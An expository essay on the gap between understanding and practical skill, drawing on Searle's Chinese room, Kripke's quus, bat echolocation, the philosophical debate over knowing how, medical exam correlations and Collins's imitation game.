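A table of answers is much more practical when the questions are predictable. If a lecturer always gives three echo delays in air, each a whole number of milliseconds from 1 to 50, he has only 125,000 possible questions, and a phone could easily store all the answers. A student with a good memory might prepare for the 20 questions he has set in previous years. His five questions are evidence against memorising only if he could have asked many others that she could not have predicted.

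### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle described a case in which no new question could reveal a lack of understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines that he is locked in a room with a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to choose which Chinese characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. Searle says he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program also handles symbols only by their form, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

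The room is harder to expose than Block's machine because its rule book could contain rules for working out the answers instead of listing them in advance. If someone passed in the question about the moth, the tree and the fish, Searle might multiply the delays by different speeds and put the results in order without knowing that the symbols had anything to do with echoes. Block's machine would have a separate entry for each version of that question. If sound travelled at a different speed, its programmers would have to change every affected entry, whereas whoever wrote the rule book might have to change only one number.

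One of several replies Searle discussed in the paper, the "systems reply", is that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but is part of a system that does, along with the rules and his notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that there would then be two systems in one head, and that when the man says in English that he understands nothing, he speaks for only one of them. This answer is coherent, and Searle's main objection is that it is implausible, so the example alone doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese.

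The "robot reply" is that the symbols would have meaning if the program controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, because it could then connect the word for a tree with trees. Searle answered that the cameras would only send the man more symbols. He added that anyone who makes this reply tacitly agrees with him that handling symbols is not enough without the right connections to the world.

The "other minds reply" is the most relevant to testing. On this view, we judge whether other people understand Chinese by how they behave, so we should judge the room the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. That is a fair answer, but if he is right, it affects how we detect understanding. A program that answered as well as a native speaker without understanding Chinese would be just as likely to give each right answer, so the likelihood ratio would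 always be 1. An observer would have to look at something else, such as how the thing that answered was built or how it had learned.

When a person is answering, we already know something about how the answers are produced. Nobody could follow the rule book in Searle's Chinese room by hand fast enough to hold a conversation, and a biology student learned her language the same way her lecturer did. The thought experiment therefore gives the lecturer almost no reason to doubt her understanding. It is more relevant to computers, which can now converse fluently in Chinese, although language models also make errors that a person who understood the subject would be unlikely to make.

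### Plus and quus

Searle's example specifies which rules the man is following. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked how anyone could know which rule a person was following, and whether there was any fact about it to know. Suppose that a woman has done many sums but has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

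x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and otherwise x quus y = 5

She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus. All her earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. Her new answer doesn't show that she means addition either, because it also fits infinitely many other functions, such as one that departs from addition above 1,000.

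Something like this happens in real classrooms. Taking the smaller digit from the larger gives the right answer to every subtraction problem without borrowing, and wrong answers when borrowing is needed. Benny's rule for decimals agrees with the correct one until he has to add. But a teacher can predict where these rules will fail, such as where the procedure gets more complicated or where a pupil carries a method over from one operation to another. No pupil has any reason to change her method at 57, so a teacher can give a rule that changes there a very low prior probability.

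Kripke did not think that an appeal to probability answers the sceptic. The sceptic asks what fact about the woman would make it true that she meant addition, and until we know that, we can't say what is supposed to be probable. Her past answers can't be that fact, because they fit both functions. A rule she had in mind can't be that fact either, because she could have applied it in more than one way, like Wittgenstein's pupil with his formula. Kripke argued that the fact also can't be how she is disposed to answer, because she is disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are so large that she would die before she finished adding them.

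Kripke thought Wittgenstein accepted that there was no such fact. On Kripke's reading, we may say that someone means addition if her answers agree often enough with those of the people around her, and we take it back if she starts to go badly wrong. Many philosophers have looked for the missing fact instead. David Lewis suggested that addition is a more natural function than quus, and that this helps to make addition what the woman means unless something about her favours quus.

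Whichever view is right, the sceptic's argument applies equally to the teacher and the pupil, and to someone who has done five sums and someone who has done five thousand. It therefore can't be a reason to trust one pupil's answers less than another's. A teacher who suspects that a pupil has learned the wrong rule can set the pupil 85 − 37 and 103 − 45 instead of 68 + 57.

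## Understanding a skill without being able to perform it

Even if the lecturer has ruled out memorised answers, shortcuts and help from a friend by phone, and is confident that the biology student understands how bats echolocate, he has no reason to think that she could find a moth in the dark by echolocation. A harder question than putting echoes in order makes it easier to distinguish her understanding from the ability she lacks.

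### Predicting the calls of a new bat

The lectures covered these points:

- Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, so an echo that takes 6 milliseconds, there and back, comes from an object about 1 metre away.
- A call's wavelength is the speed of sound divided by the call's frequency. At 50 kilohertz, or 50,000 vibrations a second, it is about 7 millimetres. An object much smaller than the wavelength returns only a weak echo.
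- If a call lasts longer than the sound takes to reach an object and return, the bat is still calling when the echo arrives, which makes the echo hard to hear.

The lecturer then describes a new species. It catches flying insects about 7 millimetres across, half a metre in front of foliage, and has to detect them from a metre away. He asks what its calls are probably like.

The insect's echo begins about 6 milliseconds after the call does, so the call should last less than 6 milliseconds. The leaves are 1.5 metres from the bat, and their echo begins after about 9 milliseconds. The insect's echo lasts as long as the call, so the two echoes will overlap unless the call is kept to 3 milliseconds. The lectures mentioned only that a bat's own call can drown out an echo, so the student had to see for herself that an echo from leaves could do the same.

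She chooses a frequency of about 50 kilohertz. A much lower call would have a wavelength longer than the insect and return a weaker echo. A much higher call would gain little, and air would absorb it faster.

Research on real bats supports her reasoning. Denzinger and Schnitzler (2013), in *Bat guilds, a concept to classify the highly diverse foraging and echolocation*, report that bats tend to avoid both kinds of overlap. By their figures, each extra millisecond of call adds 0.17 metres both to the zone in front of the bat where its own call interferes and to the zone in front of the background. If a bat is 5 metres from vegetation, a 10-millisecond call leaves a clear band only 1.6 metres deep between those zones, while a 3-millisecond call leaves nearly 4 metres. As for wavelength, *It's not black or white* reports that echoes measured from five objects of different sizes grew steadily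 stronger until the object was about as large as the wavelength, then levelled off.

The common pipistrelle, a small European bat, hunts in places like those the lecturer described. *Scanning Behavior in Echolocating Common Pipistrelle Bats (Pipistrellus pipistrellus)* gives the average duration and final frequency of its calls at three sites. The table also lists how far an insect would need to be from the background to return a clear echo, and the wavelength at the final frequency.

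| Site | Length of call | Gap needed | Final frequency | Wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 3.1 ms | 0.53 m | 48.0 kHz | 7.1 mm |
| Farm, along a house wall | 3.0 ms | 0.51 m | 46.5 kHz | 7.4 mm |
| Garden | 3.8 ms | 0.65 m | 48.4 kHz | 7.1 mm |

The close match with 3 milliseconds is partly due to the lecturer's choice of distances. If he had put the insects a metre from the leaves, her limit would have been 6 milliseconds. Her reasoning also gives only a maximum call length. To explain why bats don't make their calls shorter, she would need to know that a longer call puts more energy into the echo. She also couldn't have predicted the shape of the call from what she was taught. According to *Responses of aerial insectivorous bats to local and landscape-level features*, bats that hunt near edges typically use a steep downward sweep followed by a shallower part that covers a narrow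 range of frequencies.

She might also have recited the pipistrelle's calls from a field guide she remembered. The lecturer can check by changing the case. If the insects are half the size, the frequency should double to about 100 kilohertz. If they fly only 25 centimetres from the leaves, the calls should last no more than about 1.5 milliseconds. If two echoes arrive after the same delay, they come from the same distance, even if one is fainter. *A comprehensive computational model of animal biosonar signal processing* explains that delay depends only on distance, while loudness also depends on the object's size.

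The most revealing change is to put the insects on the leaves. The gap is then almost zero, so no call is short enough. A student who understands the lectures should say that the bat can't separate the two echoes by timing and must find its prey some other way. Denzinger and Schnitzler describe several ways. Some bats listen for sounds that the prey makes. Natterer's bat uses very steep sweeps, which tolerate some overlap. Others, such as horseshoe bats, use long calls with a constant pitch and recognise an insect by the rhythm its wingbeats give the echo. Because a bat's forward flight raises the echo's pitch, these bats adjust their calls so that the echo returns at the pitch they hear best. The call itself is at a lower pitch that they hear poorly, so it doesn't drown out the echo.

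A student who knew only the three points from the lectures would wrongly predict that a horseshoe bat makes short calls. She would have correctly applied an incomplete account, like the student who concluded that aeroplanes can't fly upside down.

### What the student still can't do

If she answers all these questions well, she understands how the length and pitch of a call depend on the size of the prey and its distance from the bat and the leaves. But she probably needed several minutes and a pencil. The pipistrelles in the forest flew at 5.4 metres per second and called about every 91 milliseconds, so they covered only about half a metre between calls. A hunting bat has to hear the echoes, pick out the insect and steer towards it while flying.

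The student can't make or hear a sound at 50 kilohertz, since human hearing stops at about 20. Even if someone recorded the echoes and slowed them down, she would have to learn to hear distances in them, which is different from calculating a distance from a written number. Her answers also leave open the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat.

Someone who knew the lectures as well as she does would be about equally likely to answer correctly whether or not they could hunt like a bat. Her correct answer is therefore almost no evidence about whether she has that skill, and the lecturer already knew that no human has it.

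### People who echolocate

The example is less clear-cut if "echolocate" means finding one's way by sound, because some people can do that. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation* reports on a study of four blind experts who use mouth clicks in daily life and had been practising for between 11 and about 57 years.

Other people can learn much faster than that. Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, trained blind and sighted people aged 21 to 79 in 20 sessions over ten weeks. *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults* describes the programme. Each session lasted two hours, which makes 40 hours in all, divided fairly evenly among four activities:

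- judging which of two discs was larger
- judging which way a plank was turned
- finding a way through a virtual maze, using recorded echoes
- exploring real places indoors and outdoors with an experimenter

Norman and colleagues found that both blind and sighted people improved considerably on every measure, and in some cases performed about as well as experts by the end of the course. Sighted people sometimes did better than blind people, but this may have been because they were younger, with a median age of 26 compared with 45.

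Being human doesn't prevent the biology student from learning to echolocate, but it does prevent her from hunting as a pipistrelle does. The highest sound she can hear has a wavelength of about 17 millimetres, more than twice the width of the insects, so they would return only weak echoes to any click she could use. She lacks the organs to catch insects by echo, but she may need only practice to find a doorway. The lecturer can be certain that she can't hunt like a bat, but to learn whether she can find a doorway, he has to take her into a dark corridor. Her written answers might be very slight evidence that she can, since people who have trained in echolocation may be more likely to have read about it.

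A description of a skill can also help someone acquire it. The boys who had read about refraction needed slightly fewer shots to hit the underwater target than those who had not. Norman and colleagues compared blind people with sighted people, so their results don't show how much an explanation would add to practice. The student would at least know some sensible ways to begin, such as clicking at a large wall and walking towards it, because she knows that the echo will come back sooner and sooner. But from a metre away the echo returns after 6 milliseconds, usually too soon for a person to hear it as a second sound. She would have to learn to notice a change in the click itself, and knowing the formula for distance would not teach her to do that.

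### Whether knowing how is knowing facts

After the student's success, the lecturer might say, "She knows how to echolocate, but she can't do it." Philosophers disagree about whether this can be true. Intellectualists hold that knowing how to do something is knowing facts about how to do it, or being in a similar state of mind, while anti-intellectualists hold that it is an ability.

Ryle, the best-known opponent of intellectualism, made his main argument against it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He attacked the idea that to do something intelligently, a person must first consider some fact or rule and then act on it. Considering a fact is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly. If acting intelligently always required considering something first, then considering that intelligently would require considering something else before it, and nobody could ever begin. The Stanford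 Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this argument in detail.

The philosopher Carl Ginet replied that people use knowledge without first considering it. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because she knows that this opens the door, without needing to think about it. Ginet's reply is convincing and allows that her know-how may consist of facts, but it doesn't defend the idea that a skilled person consults those facts before acting. That idea fits the biology student at her desk better than it fits a bat or a cyclist.

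Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001 with an argument about language. Someone who knows where a film is showing knows a fact that answers the question "Where is it showing?" They proposed that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle likewise knows a fact about a particular way of riding, namely that it is a way for her to ride.

Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, explains the difficulty using Stanley and Williamson's example of Hannah, who can't ride a bicycle. John cycles past and tells her, truly, that this is a way for her to ride too. She now knows the required fact, but she still doesn't know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson answer that she must also think of that way of riding under what they call a "practical mode of presentation". They compare her with a man who looks in a mirror and sees someone with burning trousers, but doesn't realise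 that he is looking at himself. In one sense he knows whose trousers are burning, since he can point to the man, but he doesn't think of that man as himself.

Critics complain that this practical way of thinking is obscure, or just know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese, herself an intellectualist, tries to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out. On her version, anyone who thinks of a task practically must be able to perform all its steps, so know-how does require ability.

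Stanley and Williamson can deny that the biology student knows how to echolocate. They distinguish knowing how someone could do something from knowing how one could do it oneself, and their theory is about the second. The student knows how a bat could find an insect half a metre from a leaf, but she doesn't know of any way she could find it herself, and she doesn't think of the bat's way practically. An intellectualist and an anti-intellectualist can therefore both say that she understands echolocation without knowing how to hunt by it.

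Both can also accept that lectures alone would not give her the skill. If Mark knows that Turin is in northern Italy and tells John, who believes him, then John knows it too. But John may still be unable to swim after Mark tells him how. Ted Poston used this contrast to argue that know-how can't be knowledge of facts. One reply is that people can't pass on every kind of factual knowledge just by talking. A witness who saw a murder can tell a lawyer who did it, but the lawyer won't know it in the way the witness does.

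### The ski instructor and the pianist

Stanley and Williamson gave two examples to show that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. One was a ski instructor who knows how to perform a stunt but can't perform it herself. The other was a master pianist who lost both arms in a car accident but still knows how to play.

John Bengson and Marc Moffett, who are also intellectualists, later expanded the instructor example. Their instructor, Pat, has taught complex stunts for twenty years and is considered the best at teaching them. Some of his students have competed in the Olympics, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. In 2009, Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright reported that they had presented this story to 190 people. According to Barker, 81 per cent of them thought that Pat knows how to do the stunts even though he can't do them.

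Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, predicted that most English speakers would not say this about such an instructor, or that it would depend on how one told the story. The survey counts against the first prediction but not the second. It also doesn't settle the philosophical question, because "Pat knows how to perform the stunts" can mean that he knows how one performs them, and nobody disputes that he knows this. Gonnerman, Mortensen and Robbins (2021) conclude from four further studies that the ordinary concept of knowing how combines features of both philosophical views. If so, neither side can win the debate by appealing to what most people would say.

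Bengson and Moffett contrasted Pat with Albert, an unathletic scientist who can't ski but has studied which muscles a skier must contract, and when. They argue that Albert knows only how one does the stunts, while Pat also knows how to do them. On their theory, know-how is a state that could guide someone in doing something successfully and on purpose, even if it never guides the person who has it.

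Barker replies that Albert's knowledge could guide someone too. A skier could think "contract this muscle now" on the way down the slope. If Pat knows how to do the stunts without being able to, then so does Albert, a conclusion Bengson and Moffett themselves find implausible. Barker suggests that Pat seems different partly because he knows how to teach, and partly because we imagine he would come closer to succeeding if he tried. The second explanation helps the anti-intellectualist, because it bases Pat's know-how on his being closer to having the ability.

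Bengson and Moffett's own earlier example adds to the difficulty. In *Know-how and concept possession* (2007), they describe an expert on the muscles of the face who has taught himself to wiggle his nose but has never managed to wiggle his ears, despite daily practice. They say that "of course" he knows how to wiggle his ears. Like Albert's, his knowledge is about which muscles to flex. They could point to his success with his nose, but that is an ability, and on their view know-how isn't supposed to depend on having an ability.

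The pianist is a better case for the intellectualists, because hardly anyone would say that she forgot how to play the moment she lost her arms in the accident. Noë answers that a person may be unable to play either because she never acquired the skill or because she has it but lacks something she needs to use it, such as a piano. He thinks we treat the loss of the pianist's arms like the loss of her piano. This comparison becomes less plausible as the years pass, partly because the brain reorganises after an amputation and may lose what made playing possible.

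Barker makes a similar distinction between a general ability and the opportunity to use it. A pastry chef who has run out of butter can't make puff pastry this afternoon but hasn't lost the ability to make it. If surgeons gave the pianist new hands and she could play again, she must have kept the general ability. Barker concludes that she has both the know-how and the ability, so her case isn't an example of know-how without ability.

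This stretches the word "ability" a long way. If an orchestra asked whether the pianist was able to perform next week, the answer would be no. But Barker's test, which is to imagine the obstacle removed, is useful even for someone who would rather use another word. The pianist would play if her hands worked, while the biology student would still have to learn to use a bat's throat and ears if she had them. Pat's case depends on why he can't do the stunts, and the story gives no reason. If arthritis is all that stops him, he may be like the pianist, but if he never learned the movements, he is more like the student.

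### Learning by practising

Bengson and Moffett give another reason to think that know-how can come before ability. A figure skater practises the salchow, a jump from one foot to the other, before she can do it. They ask what she could be practising if she didn't already know how to do the jump.

Practice is puzzling for both intellectualists and anti-intellectualists. Piñeros Glasscock's *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How* describes a beginner learning to make paella. She often burns the rice, but today she makes a good dish. She seems to have cooked it intentionally, since she turned down the heat when necessary and added water after spilling some. Many philosophers hold that nobody can do something intentionally without knowing how to do it. But if she already knows how to make paella, she can't still be learning how.

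Piñeros Glasscock's solution is that know-how comes in degrees. The beginner knows how to make paella to some extent, and each attempt can add to that. This also seems right for Norman and colleagues' trainees. Someone who could tell a large disc from a small one after five weeks, but still got lost in the maze, would partly know how to echolocate. The question about the skater also becomes less of a problem. She knows enough about the jump to attempt it, and may already be able to do some of the movements, without fully knowing how to do it.

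If know-how comes in degrees, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the biology student has the skill either. After a weekend of clicking at walls, she might have a little of it. Her predictions about bats would be no better than on Friday, so the lecturer could not use them to tell how much of the skill she had learned.

### When understanding brings the ability with it

For some activities, knowing how to do them requires being able to do them. Bengson and Moffett find nothing odd in saying that the Olympic skater Irina Slutskaya knows how to do a quintuple salchow, a jump with five full turns in the air, but is unable to do one. However, it sounds contradictory to say that she knows how to add but is unable to.

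They rule out the explanation that "knows how" has two meanings. If it did, a sentence that used it once for both activities should sound like a bad joke, as "Irina drove her trainer crazy and her mother to the airport" does. But "Irina knows how to do a quintuple salchow and elementary addition" sounds fine. The difference isn't simply between mental and physical activities, since a mathematician may know a method for finding any digit of π but be unable to find one so far along that the calculation would outlast him. Barker says the mathematician does have the ability, since he can start the calculation, but will never finish using it.

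Bengson and Moffett's own explanation starts from what it takes to understand each activity:

1. Anyone who knows how to add must understand addition, at least a little. A child who has only memorised that one and one make two doesn't yet know how to add.
2. Understanding addition requires a reasonable grasp of the concept "plus".
3. Nobody has a reasonable grasp of that concept unless she can work out some simple sums. If Irina, wide awake and trying her best, answers "one plus one" with 1, then 0, then 11, she hasn't grasped it.

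On this view, anyone who knows how to add can add, and the same is true of multiplication and simple steps in logic, such as inferring that it is raining from "it is raining and it is cold". But a person can have a good grasp of what a salchow is without being able to do one.

Someone might object that a person could understand addition perfectly but have a brain disorder that made her subtract whenever she tried to add, so that she answered 2 when asked for seven plus five. Bengson and Moffett reply that she can add if she adds correctly in her head and then reports the wrong number, but that if she never adds correctly at all, it is doubtful that she knows how. This is reasonable, but it makes the link between know-how and ability harder to test, since an observer sees only her answer.

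Like the salchow, echolocation is something a person can understand from lectures without being able to do it. But the student's work on the new bat also included multiplying, dividing and drawing inferences, which are like addition.

How far the biology student's understanding falls short of a skill depends on how much of the skill is reasoning. If a ship's instruments measure how long an echo takes to return from the seabed, finding the depth only requires multiplying that time by the speed of sound in water and halving the result. She could do that job the same day, because the instruments would make the sound and detect the echo, which are the parts of echolocation she can't do.

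### Skill without a description

People can also have a skill without being able to describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of ball players, who shift their gaze ahead of a ball one or more times as it flies towards them but believe they are watching it the whole time. They can catch the ball, but if a coach asked them how they do it, they would sincerely give a false account.

Some philosophers use such cases against intellectualism. If know-how consisted of knowing facts, the players should believe those facts, but they believe something else. Intellectualists can reply that the players show what they believe by how they act, whatever they say. They can add that explaining how to do something is a separate skill. Stanley imagines a punch-drunk boxer who knows a fact about how he fights southpaws but can't put it into words alone. He can express it by acting out his method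 and saying, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw."

The case of a patient known as H.M. provides firmer evidence. In the 1950s, surgeons removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he couldn't form new memories of facts or events. When researchers asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching only its reflection in a mirror, he improved over ten trials. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, argues that H.M. gained know-how without gaining knowledge of facts, and that Stanley and Williamson must therefore be wrong.

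Defenders of intellectualism answer that H.M. could not begin a trial until someone reminded him what the task was, so his performance depended on knowing at least one fact as well as on trained movements. That is a fair point about his performance, but if the instructions were the same each time, they can't explain why he traced better on the tenth trial than on the first. Stanley himself, writing with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, seems to accept that skill involves more than knowledge of facts.

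Being able to do something doesn't always mean knowing how to do it. Katherine Hawley imagines Susie, who wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but Susie absent-mindedly taps on the cigarette packet whenever she smokes, and the tapping infuriates him. She succeeds every time, but almost nobody would say that she knows how to annoy him. If she switched from cigarettes to a pipe, she would stop annoying him and not know why.

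An observer who relied on descriptions would therefore misjudge people in both directions. One of the blind experts had been using echoes for about 57 years, and could have done so without ever learning the speed of sound. If he took the biology student's examination, he might predict the wrong calls for the new bat and still be able to navigate by echoes. Researchers have compared how well people talk about a practice with how well they perform it, but this examination would not test his echolocation, so a low mark would be no evidence that he couldn't do it.

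## What written and spoken tests reveal about practical skill

Medical students have to learn what to do for a patient and how to do it with their own hands. Practical examinations are expensive because an examiner has to watch each student treat an actor or a mannequin. If written examinations picked out the same students, schools could drop most of the practical ones, so researchers have given doctors and students both kinds of test and compared the marks. Sociologists have also asked whether an expert can tell from conversation alone who has practised a skill and who has only heard about it.

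### Miller's pyramid

Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, divided medical competence into four levels, arranged as a pyramid. For putting a drip into a patient's arm, they might look like this, from the bottom up:

- Knows: the student can say which veins are suitable.
- Knows how: when she reads about a patient with poor veins, she can work out what to do.
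- Shows how: she puts a needle into a model arm while an examiner watches.
- Does: she puts in drips properly on an ordinary night shift.

Norcini's *Work based assessment* (2003) explains that the top level of Miller's pyramid differs from the others because it concerns a doctor's normal work, not an artificial test. According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller thought no single method could assess everything a doctor does and that each level needed its own methods.

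The phrase "knows how" can confuse readers of Ryle. In the pyramid it means being able to apply knowledge, which a student can do at a desk. The biology student reached that level when she worked out the new bat's calls, but she could not have reached the next one.

### Written marks and practical marks

In *Assessment of competence in technical clinical skills of general practitioners*, Jansen, Tan and colleagues (1995) gave 49 Dutch general practitioners and 47 trainees a practical test and a written test. The two-hour practical test had eight stations. At the resuscitation station, doctors had to place their hands correctly on a mannequin, press its chest 15 times in ten seconds and make the chest rise when they breathed into its mouth. In the written test, they marked statements about such procedures true or false. One statement was that an infant's head should be tilted back less than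 an adult's.

The correlation between the doctors' written and practical marks was 0.29. A correlation of 1 would mean that the written marks predicted the practical marks exactly, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them at all.

The tests themselves were partly to blame for the low figure. A doctor's mark on eight stations depends on which eight she happens to get, and this kind of luck hides some of the real relation between knowledge and skill. Researchers estimate a test's reliability, which is 1 if the test would always put people in the same order and 0 if the order is pure chance. They can then correct the correlation:

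corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

The practical test had a reliability of 0.43 and the written test 0.68. Correcting for these reliabilities gives a correlation of 0.54 between the two tests. If we count only the written questions on the same topics as the practical stations, the observed correlation is 0.33 and both reliabilities are 0.43, so the corrected correlation is 0.33/0.43, or 0.77.

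That high figure is only a rough estimate of the correlation two perfect tests would show. With only 96 doctors, an observed correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.50. Dividing those limits by 0.43 gives a range from 0.3 to above 1, the maximum possible correlation. A high value is still plausible, since Jansen and colleagues cite two earlier studies of medical students that found correlations of 0.88 and 0.89. But an examiner judging one doctor has only that doctor's actual marks, which predict much less than perfect tests would.

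Other researchers have found similarly weak relations before correction. *Impact of integrating objective structured clinical examination into academic student assessment* lists a British study by Smith and colleagues (1984), which also included a spoken examination. *Preparedness and performance in pediatric assessment* compared written and practical marks in two classes of French students. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations Provide Valid Clinical Skills Assessment* compared the top two levels of the pyramid, using students' practical examinations and ratings of their emergency department shifts.

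| People tested | Marks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 96 Dutch doctors and trainees | Written and practical | 0.29 |
| 229 British students | Multiple-choice and practical | 0.34 |
| 229 British students | Spoken and practical | 0.08 |
| 345 French students | Written and practical | 0.29 |
| 492 French students | Written and practical | 0.21 |
| 239 students in emergency medicine | Practical and rated hospital work | 0.40 |

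Of the French students who scored in the top third on the written examination, 45 per cent also scored in the top third on the practical one. If the two sets of results were unrelated, about 34 per cent would have done so.

The spoken examination was the worst predictor of the practical marks, and its correlation with them could easily be due to chance, even though examiners may feel that they learn a lot about a student from a few minutes of conversation. Doctors' ratings of their own skills were not much better. In the Dutch study, the experienced doctors rated themselves higher than the trainees did, but both groups averaged 56 per cent on the practical test.

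Most of these written tests asked for facts students could memorise, so they mainly tested the bottom level of the pyramid. A test that made students work out new cases might predict practical skill better. The research is also weak overall. *Comparability of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs) and Written Tests* found 21 studies that compared the two kinds of examination, none randomised.

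### One hour of practice

A randomised trial of training shows more clearly how knowledge and skill can differ. Jansen, Scherpbier and colleagues (1996), in *Performance-based assessment in continuing medical education for general practitioners*, gave 71 doctors an hour's training in each of four skills. They randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. One group began with examining and injecting shoulders, and the other with resuscitation and intravenous cannulation (putting a tube into a vein). Everyone took a practical test of all four skills halfway through the day, so each group could be compared with doctors who had not yet had the same training.

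Before the course, the doctors averaged 76 per cent on written questions about cannulation. On the practical test, those who had not yet trained in it averaged 50 per cent, and those who had trained averaged 78. The written average after the course was 79, so an hour of practice had greatly improved the doctors' practical skill but hardly changed their written scores.

The researchers think the written questions were too easy to show any improvement, and they are probably right. There were only six, because the researchers found it difficult to write more that were worth asking. This may be because doctors learning cannulation are learning to feel when a needle has entered a vein, and true-or-false questions can test little of that.

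Training raised both written and practical marks for the other three skills. But when the researchers compared the two marks for each skill, both before and after training, the correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.43. They concluded that knowledge about a specific skill poorly predicts how well a doctor performs it. Short tests and small groups would make such correlations erratic anyway, so these results are better evidence that examiners can't rely on a written test of one skill than that knowledge and skill are unrelated.

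### When everyone has studied and practised

Even if better tests confirmed a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9, we could infer little from it about someone who had learned only the theory.

If every member of a swimming club spent as many hours reading about strokes as swimming, those who put in the most hours would have both the best marks on a written test and the fastest times. Marks and times would be highly correlated even if reading did nothing for anyone's speed. A newcomer who had read for a thousand hours but never swum would get the top mark, and anyone who used the club's figures to predict her speed would expect her to be its fastest swimmer, though she might not be able to swim at all.

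*The Academic Backbone* analysed the marks of about 600 London medical students, who took written and practical examinations in each of their five years. Most of the variation in marks came from a single factor, meaning that students who did well in one examination tended to do well in all of them. There was a hint of a second factor, but it separated the first two years from the later, clinical ones, not written marks from practical ones. Ability and hard work would explain the single factor, because they help with both book study and clinical work. These results can't be used to predict the marks of a student who skipped every practical class, because she would not be typical of the group.

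*Correlation of a written test of skills and a performance based test* reports that a written test of 132 true-or-false questions predicted students' practical marks to some extent at two traditional medical schools. But a correlation like this concerns how students rank against each other, so it can hold even when all of them have poor practical skills. In *Unsatisfactory basic skills performance by students in traditional medical curricula*, Remmen et al. (1998) studied final-year students at two schools that left most of the teaching of basic skills to hospital placements, and judged their skills unsatisfactory.

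Nobody in the biology student's class has practised echolocation. If the lecturer took them all into a dark corridor, they would all fail to detect the door, and their written marks would not correlate with their performance because their performance would not vary. Among experienced doctors, a low correlation between written marks and performance doesn't show that knowledge is useless to them, since they may all know enough already.

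### Talking like a physicist

A student can pass a written test by learning a revision sheet, but a long conversation with experts is harder to prepare for. In the mid-1990s the sociologist Harry Collins began immersing himself in the community of physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. By the end of the decade he was joining in their technical arguments, although he couldn't do their experiments or mathematics.

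*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO project. LIGO was building detectors with arms 4 kilometres long, and some critics feared that unknown sources of noise would spoil the measurements. Barish pointed out that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced the noise to nearly the level LIGO needed. He argued that making the arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining improvement.

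Collins then asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which increases the amount of light in the machine. Barish said it had not. The large detectors would need it, so Collins asked whether some noise might depend on power recycling. "Of course," said Barish, though he thought such noise would take hard work to deal with and was not a fundamental obstacle.

Collins had found a difference between the two machines that weakened Barish's argument. He drew on the views of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist and had heard from a former director that new noise appeared whenever the arrangement changed, but he had to see that these remarks answered what Barish had just said. Like the biology student, he was applying what he had been told to a point nobody had prepared him for.

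Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Their examples of interactional expertise include specialist journalists, managers of technical projects and sports coaches who have never played. Pat, the ski instructor who can't do the stunts he teaches, would probably qualify too.

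Collins and Evans's central claim is that an individual can learn the language of a practice without taking part in it, though a community cannot. Nobody would have developed a way of talking about tennis if nobody had ever played it. But a person can now learn that language by spending enough time with players, and can come to understand tennis without playing. Collins and Evans add that this understanding can be as good as a player's for making technical judgements, though it would not enable the person to play.

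They also propose a "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that a person who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become so fluent that no test using language alone would distinguish her from one. If that is true, someone who has had enough of these conversations is equally likely to give fluent answers whether or not she has the skill (a likelihood ratio of 1), however long the examiner questions her. Fluent talk from a stranger would still be some evidence of skill, because most people who talk like surgeons are surgeons.

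### The imitation game

To test such claims, Collins and Evans adapted the Turing test into what they call the imitation game. In a game about colour blindness, it might go as follows:

1. A colour-blind judge sits at a computer. Two other people, whom she can't see, sit at theirs. One is colour-blind and the other has normal colour vision.
2. The judge types any question that she thinks will tell them apart.
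3. The colour-blind player answers truthfully. The other player answers as though he were colour-blind.
4. The judge reads the two answers side by side and asks another question if she wants to. Judges usually ask six to eight.
5. She decides which player is pretending, says how confident she is and gives her reasons.

The researchers then reverse the roles, so that a judge with normal vision has to spot a colour-blind person who is pretending to see colours. Collins and Evans expected colour-blind people to pretend successfully, because they have listened to others talk about colour all their lives. Most people have heard very little about what colour blindness is like, so the researchers expected those with normal vision to be caught when they pretended to be colour-blind. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?*, Collins has said that the colour-blind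 players were indistinguishable from people who see colours.

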